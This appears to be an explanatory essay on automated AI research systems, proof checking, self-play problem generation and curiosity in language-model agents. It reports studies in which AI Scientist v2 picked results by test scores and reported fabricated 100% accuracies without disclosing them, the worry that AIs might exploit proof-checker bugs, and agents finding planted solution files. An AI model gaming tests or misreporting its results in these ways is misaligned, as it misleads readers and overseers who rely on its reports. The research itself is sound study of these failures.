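A system that runs its own experiments also has to choose which results to develop and report. In machine learning, researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a method on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between methods, and save the third (the test set) for a final measurement. Suppose ten methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tries each on 1,000 test questions. The highest score will probably be about 82%, by chance. If the researcher reports only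 that score, readers will believe in an improvement that doesn't exist.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether AI scientist systems choose results in this way. They asked each system to select one of five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and asked again. A system that followed normal practice would have made the same choices both times.

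| System | Chose the best version, original scores | Chose it, reversed test scores | Chose the worst version, original scores | Chose it, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores influenced both systems' choices, and AI Scientist v2 usually followed them. The experiment isolates the cause well because nothing else changed between the two conditions. It can't show how common the fault is because it covered only two systems and one invented task.

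Luo and colleagues also looked for more deliberate kinds of cheating and found less. Neither system trained on the test data or reported only the measure that made its results look best. But AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest group of benchmark datasets 47% of the time when it was shown the best published scores, compared with 18% when it wasn't. In another test, the researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the answers, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. Three of AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100%, after using only part of the data or making up their own, and the finished papers did not always include this information.

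A reader would be unlikely to notice such faults from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked another language model to distinguish papers with these faults from papers without them. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the program and the record of the experiments. They recommend that journals require both for research by AI systems. For a surprising finding, the most important part of the record is how many things the system tried before reaching it.

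### When a checker can settle the question

All these problems depend on the chance that a test accepts a false hypothesis. If that chance is zero, any hypothesis that passes the test has a 100% probability of being true by the formula for positive results, even if it was very unlikely beforehand. A search for surprising findings could still fail often and waste a lot of computing power, but it couldn't produce false discoveries.

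Mathematics comes very close to this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified that it is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

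The certificate rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement, so he had not proved something slightly different. Several separately written programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added axiom that contains the conclusion.

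The checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an AI agent attempt this without being told to. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof is his response to this worry, and it comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. A false proof would have to pass all the checkers, so an AI could not present one as a new result by exploiting a bug in just one of them.

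Other important results have had the same kind of check. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written it entirely in Lean.

A proof checker guarantees that a theorem is true, but not that it is useful. It would accept 17,203 + 1 = 17,204 as readily as the Riemann hypothesis, and a system rewarded for every new theorem could produce such sums forever. The Riemann proof was valuable because mathematicians had wanted an answer for more than 160 years. But it is hard to learn from. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, and the reader might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

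Games offer a similar check. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played a stone where players learn never to put one, and some observers thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals now study the idea behind the move. One win is weaker evidence than a proof, but players could test the move in as many more games as they liked.

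In most sciences, checking a claim is slow and incomplete. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts automated proof checking, which takes seconds, with the search for better battery materials. A computer simulation takes hours and only estimates whether a new material is stable. Making the material can take months, and a disappointing measurement might be due to the shape of the sample rather than the material itself. A system that proposes thousands of surprising materials will therefore produce claims much faster than anyone can check them.

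Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry that would list every AI-generated hypothesis before anyone tests it. Readers could then see whether a surprising result was one of 5 attempts or one of 5,000. The registry would also preserve the failures, which can be useful. In a 2016 study they cite, a model that learned from unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new crystals.

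## Open-ended agents that choose their own tasks

AutoDiscovery proposes its own hypotheses, but people choose the datasets. An open-ended agent has no fixed task and decides what to try, learn or investigate next, so its objective has to rank possible tasks as well as score the results.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The output is novel if it keeps getting harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at some earlier date. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier output makes the later output easier to predict. A system is open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable.

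Television static meets neither condition, because frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 10, and watching more of it doesn't make the frames easier to predict. Mathematics has met both so far. A reader from 1850 would struggle with a paper from 1950 and struggle more with one from today, but could follow both after studying the work in between.

The definition requires neither truth nor usefulness. A novelist who keeps extending the history of an imaginary kingdom could satisfy it, since each volume is new and makes more sense to people who have read the earlier ones.

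### Asking a language model what is interesting

A robot that can walk ten steps can learn to walk eleven, then twelve. Each task is new and learnable, but learning a long series of them would be of little use. *OMNI* (2023) describes a method that uses a language model to select the learnable tasks that are also interesting. The model was trained on a large amount of human writing, so its choices should partly reflect what people find worthwhile.

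In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the tasks, as code for simulated environments. The archive of earlier tasks soon becomes too long for the model to process at once. The system therefore finds the earlier tasks most similar to each new one and uses a model to judge whether the new task adds anything interesting, which is often easier than writing a good task.

This should work well for obvious repetition, such as the twelfth step. It is less reliable for questions whose value nobody knows yet, such as the scientific hypotheses that language models rated too generously in the survey by Bao and colleagues.

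### Questions that divide the solver

Language models can also write their own training problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that match it, the Challenger earns

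r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers match.

Questions of middling difficulty are preferable because GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt earns the same reward. If the Solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of right-or-wrong rewards is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. But this argument depends on how often the Solver succeeds, and R-Zero can only measure how often the Solver's answers agree with each other.

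| Question | The Solver's ten answers | Reward before penalty | Answer used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 right | 0 | Right |
| Hard but fair | 5 right, 5 different errors | 1 | Right |
| Hard, with a tempting mistake | 5 make the mistake, 3 right, 2 other errors | 1 | Wrong |
| Ambiguous | 5 follow one reading, 5 follow various others | 1 | Arbitrary |

R-Zero trains the Solver on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, so it would include the last three questions in the table.

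A Challenger could also ask how a coin landed this morning. If the Solver answers "heads" half the time, the question earns full reward, like a television showing static. The Solver then trains on its own majority vote until it answers "heads" every time, and the reward disappears. Within the system, this looks the same as learning, but the Solver has gained no information about the coin.

Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The accuracy of the Solver's majority answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. A fixed version of the Solver scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, so the questions were also getting harder. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o makes mistakes and ambiguous questions have no correct answer, but the fall in accuracy is too large to be a sampling accident.

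The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, although between 21% and 37% of its training answers were wrong. In the fourth round, the score fell to 46.5%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. The declining accuracy of the training answers may explain the drop, but repeated training can also narrow the range of methods a model uses, so the timing alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

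### Letting a computer run the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the vote with a computer that runs code. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For example, a program might sort a list and return the second item, so that the input 4, 9, 2 gives 4. From this the system can set three kinds of problem:

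- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as right.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The system tests it on examples that the solver has not seen.

The system runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This removes most problems with random answers, though two runs alone would catch a simulated coin toss only half the time. The proposer's reward is

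r = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. It therefore favours harder problems than R-Zero does. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5.

Running the code ensures that the answer is correct, but the solver may still be unable to learn anything from it. Suppose the proposer writes a program that calculates a distant digit of π and reports whether it is odd. The program gives the same output every time, so it passes the check. The solver can't work out the digit, so it guesses and is right about half the time, which earns the proposer a reward of about 0.5. The proposer could then ask about the next digit, and the next. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as a measure of how much the model can learn from a task, but they calculate it only from the solver's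 success rate.

The method nevertheless raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on problems collected by people. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the method trained the model only on code.

R-Zero's results count against the conclusion that a reliable check always makes a better student. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on mathematics by 3.5 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.0 with a larger one. But R-Zero trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programming, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check. A fair test would give both methods the same programming problems and change only the source of the answers.

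A reliable check doesn't stop a model from narrowing either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that during Absolute Zero's training, the problems became harder while the model's uncertainty about the next token kept falling. This uncertainty stayed higher when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

### Later versions

*Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) extends the same kind of check to video. It uses programs that create short animations, such as a shell game in which a ball moves under cups. The program records every event, which provides the correct answer to a question about the video and the time of the deciding event. In one shell-game video, only two of the model's eight answers were right, and a majority vote would have chosen a wrong one. If the model had given the same wrong answer all eight times, a filter like R-Zero's would have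 discarded the question as too easy, and the model would never have corrected the mistake.

Tempo-Zero also checks that its questions are learnable. The model sees only some of the frames, so the program discards any question that those frames don't contain enough information to answer. It also recalculates the answer once with the events reversed and once with them shuffled. If the answer stays the same both times, the program discards the question because it doesn't depend on the order of events. Training on these animations improved average scores on twelve benchmarks of real video.

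When no program can supply the answer, a model may do better by solving small parts of a problem and combining the results. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these combined answers with answers the model gives directly. On grid pathfinding problems, the combined answers were 99.1% accurate in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, while every direct answer was wrong. On problems that required terminal commands, the accuracy of combined answers fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds. Combining answers slows the decline, but it only works on problems that divide into parts.

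Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, try to improve the Challenger's reward instead. They add a bonus when three solvers give different majority answers. Two of the solvers are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a Llama model. The bonus is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ.

This resembles the ensembles in the noisy-TV experiments, but those compared predictions, and three models that each predict a 50% chance of heads agree. Here each solver has to name one answer. If each is equally likely to answer heads or tails, they will split two to one in three cases out of four, so the coin question still receives an average bonus of 0.43.

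With the bonus, the average score on three competition mathematics tests rose by 1.34 points, and the score on a test of easier school problems fell by 0.60. The Challenger also had an extra round of training, which may account for part of the gain. Selvendran and Zhang did not test whether the bonus prevents the decline over several rounds.

Other successors address the content of the questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion" in which questions look different but practise the same skill. For example, a question about two trains and one about two ships may share few words but need the same equation. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so it misses this overlap and lets old questions return in later batches. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related objection that a solver's confusion doesn't show whether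 a problem would teach it to use its tools.

Problems that a model generates can be better practice than problems written by people. In *SQL-Zero* (2026), a model practised turning questions into database queries without human answers. It scored 1.8 to 3.4 points higher than a model trained on human-written examples for the same databases. Each result comes from a single training run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

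### Agents that ignore what they find

A curious agent can waste time on noise, but an agent can also fail by ignoring something useful. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where language-model agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages, it was a command described on the help page as returning the complete solution to the task.

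The table gives the ranges for three models, as percentages of all runs. Opening the file counts as using it.

| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The AppWorld command appeared in 97.5% of runs by one of the models, gpt-oss-120b, which called it in 0.5% of runs. A file named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST" did no better than one named "SOLUTION".

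On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning raised the same model's use of the planted solution from 11% of runs at low effort to 37% at high effort. Telling the model to explore and to investigate every file it found raised use from 23% to 37%. Its success on the original tasks, which had no planted solution, also rose from 40.0% to 44.5%.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that maximise curiosity also give the best performance, but this holds only for the instructions they tested, not for the tools. Giving agents a dedicated file editor made them more successful at repairing software but less likely to use the planted solution, perhaps because an agent with a good editor has less need to look around.

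Investigating can also lower performance. In one version, the researchers encrypted the solution and left a guide to decrypting it. The model then completed 37.9% of the tasks, fewer than when there was no solution to find. It may have spent its effort on decrypting the solution instead of on the task.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that training causes the habit. Agents learn from records of successful work, in which each command returns roughly what the expert expected, so they learn to look for particular information and ignore the rest. The researchers tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and came back. None made agents more likely to use the solutions.

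### Should an agent use a planted answer?

A student who finds the answer key during an exam should leave it alone. If the agents were holding back for the same reason, the results would show good conduct rather than a lack of curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues tested this explanation by having another model read what each agent wrote after seeing a solution it didn't use. It found no cases where the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% where the agent said it preferred its own approach. In at least half of the cases, the agent never mentioned the solution, though the exact share varied by model and benchmark. The researchers checked 50 of these judgements and found the quoted evidence correct in all of them.

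An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, but a further experiment also supports the conclusion that the agents probably weren't avoiding the file out of scruple. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the file, the researchers asked it whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. An agent that had deliberately left the file alone would have had little reason to change its mind.

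This doesn't settle what the agents should have done. Dharna and colleagues collect cases in which AI systems did what a task literally asked but not what was intended, and copying an answer key could easily be another. Training agents to use every planted solution might teach them to look for answer keys. The measure also counts an agent that opens the file, realises what it is and tells the user, which would be both curious and honest.

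A better test would plant information that the agent clearly should use, such as a note saying that the addresses in a customer list are two years out of date. The researchers could then check whether the agent mentions the note before it sends anything, without rewarding it for cheating.

### Five requirements for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues mean much more by curiosity than noticing a file. They set out five requirements. The fifth applies only to open-ended agents, and they propose behavioural tests for the other four.

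| A curious agent must | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask it to predict each result beforehand, then compare the prediction with what happens |
| Improve these predictions from what it observes during the task | Check that its errors on unseen cases fall more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
| Choose actions for what it expects to learn | Offer actions of similar value to the task, and see whether it prefers the more informative one and stops doing so without its intrinsic reward |
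| Keep what it has learned | Clear its context and check that its predictions stay accurate, then clear its stored memory too and check that they get worse |
| Choose what to investigate | None |

An agent trying to find out why a website is slow might suspect either the database or the network. Restarting the whole system might make the site faster in both cases, so the result would teach the agent little. Loading a page that doesn't use the database would distinguish between the two explanations. A curious agent predicts the result under each explanation, runs the second test, and remembers the answer the next time the site slows down.

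An ordinary language-model agent may meet the first two requirements within a single conversation, since its predictions can improve as results accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that it fails the next two, because it doesn't choose actions in order to learn, and it loses the improvement when its context fills up. A memory of past attempts isn't enough if the agent never uses it to decide which experiment would be most informative.

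They give WorldLLM as an example of a system that meets the first four requirements without changing the model's parameters. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as it observes results. Rewarding it for prediction error worked best. Learning progress is the better reward in theory, but it did worse because it was hard to estimate. No system they discuss fully meets the fifth requirement, though AutoDiscovery comes closest.

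The tests are a clear improvement on calling any varied output curious. Amayuelas and colleagues present them as a way to judge a system without looking inside it, but the third test involves removing the intrinsic reward, which researchers can do only if they know where it is. The tests also don't measure usefulness. An agent that steadily improved at predicting the order in which a server writes its log files could pass all four without being useful to anyone.

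### What a fixed model can measure about its own learning

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress to solve the noisy-television problem, but measuring progress usually means retraining a model after each observation. A language model seems to avoid this retraining because it can learn from its context without changing its parameters. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether the predictions of such a fixed model could measure what an agent has learned. They compared possible rewards with the information gain about how the environment works.

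Their own proposal is to predict everything that happens later twice, once with an observation in the context and once with it hidden:

r = Σ [log p(later result, observation shown) − log p(later result, observation hidden)]

Static earns no reward, because seeing one random frame doesn't help the agent predict the others. A subtler fault is that the agent can keep earning reward from something after it has learned how it works. Suppose the agent knows that a lamp has a 10% chance of switching between on and off each minute, and it looks once a minute. The expected surprisal of the next look is 0.68 bits if the agent skips the current one and 0.47 bits if it doesn't. Each look therefore earns 0.21 bits, forever, although the agent learns only whether the lamp is on.

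Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward of this kind avoids the problem in every environment. For any formula that uses a finite number of the model's predictions about parts of what happened, they construct two environments with the same average reward but different information gain, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them. The proof covers environments that are partly random and in which one state influences the next. It assumes the model already predicts as well as possible from what it has seen, so better training would not help.

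The theorem rules out a measure that is exactly right, on average, in all such environments. It doesn't show that the error is always large, and a designer who knows the environment may find a formula that works well there. It also doesn't apply to methods that update the model's parameters or read its internal state.

The problem disappears if the agent's actions don't change the environment, so that each result depends on the action and the unknown facts but not on what happened before. For example, the first toss of the bent coin gives 0.53 bits of information about which way the coin is bent. If only one more toss follows, the reward above averages 0.32 bits, which is too low because the later toss would have revealed some of the same information. As the number of later tosses grows, the average approaches 0.53 bits.

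A second reward compares the probability of the result before it happened with its probability if the agent repeated the action. For the first head, this probability rises from 50% to 82%, which gives log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.71 bits, more than the true gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the true gain always lies between the averages of the two rewards. For a fair coin, both are zero.

They tested the rewards on three tasks, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. Without noise, an agent rewarded for surprisal played Mastermind about as well as the others. When they made one colour give random feedback, the surprisal agent did worse than an agent that guessed at random, while the agents with the other two rewards still did well.

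In all three tasks, earlier actions had no effect on later results, so the experiments support the positive half of the theory but do not test the lamp problem. The predictors were also small models trained on examples of the same tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, which would make the rewards less accurate.

### Design choices

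A coding agent normally changes its environment, but engineers can often undo the changes. If the agent deletes a file to see which tests fail, they can start its next experiment from a fresh copy of the project. Each result then depends only on the experiment and the original code, as it must for in-context predictions to measure learning. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes to customers, because engineers can't reset what customers remember.

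Models that set their own problems need a source of answers other than their own majority vote, such as a program or a simulation. If there is no such source, people can check a sample of answers after every round. A sample of 200 measures an accuracy of about 80% to within 6 points, which would have been enough to detect the fall in the accuracy of R-Zero's answers from 79% to 63%. The Challenger's reward would not reveal this fall, because the Solver's answers can disagree on a bad question as easily as on a good one.

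A correct answer still doesn't make a problem worth practising. Developers could group the problems by type, test the solver on new examples of each type after every round, and stop rewarding types on which it isn't improving. The π questions would soon earn no reward. This method takes more work than counting successes, and it could drop a type just before the solver makes a breakthrough, so retrying dropped types occasionally would be sensible.

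People also have to decide which improvements they want. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a way to do this that takes fairly little human input. The task-setter gets between zero and five human-written examples each time it writes a question, so it sometimes follows them and sometimes explores freely. A company could use problems its customers have had as the examples, so that the model practices on questions somebody needed to answer.
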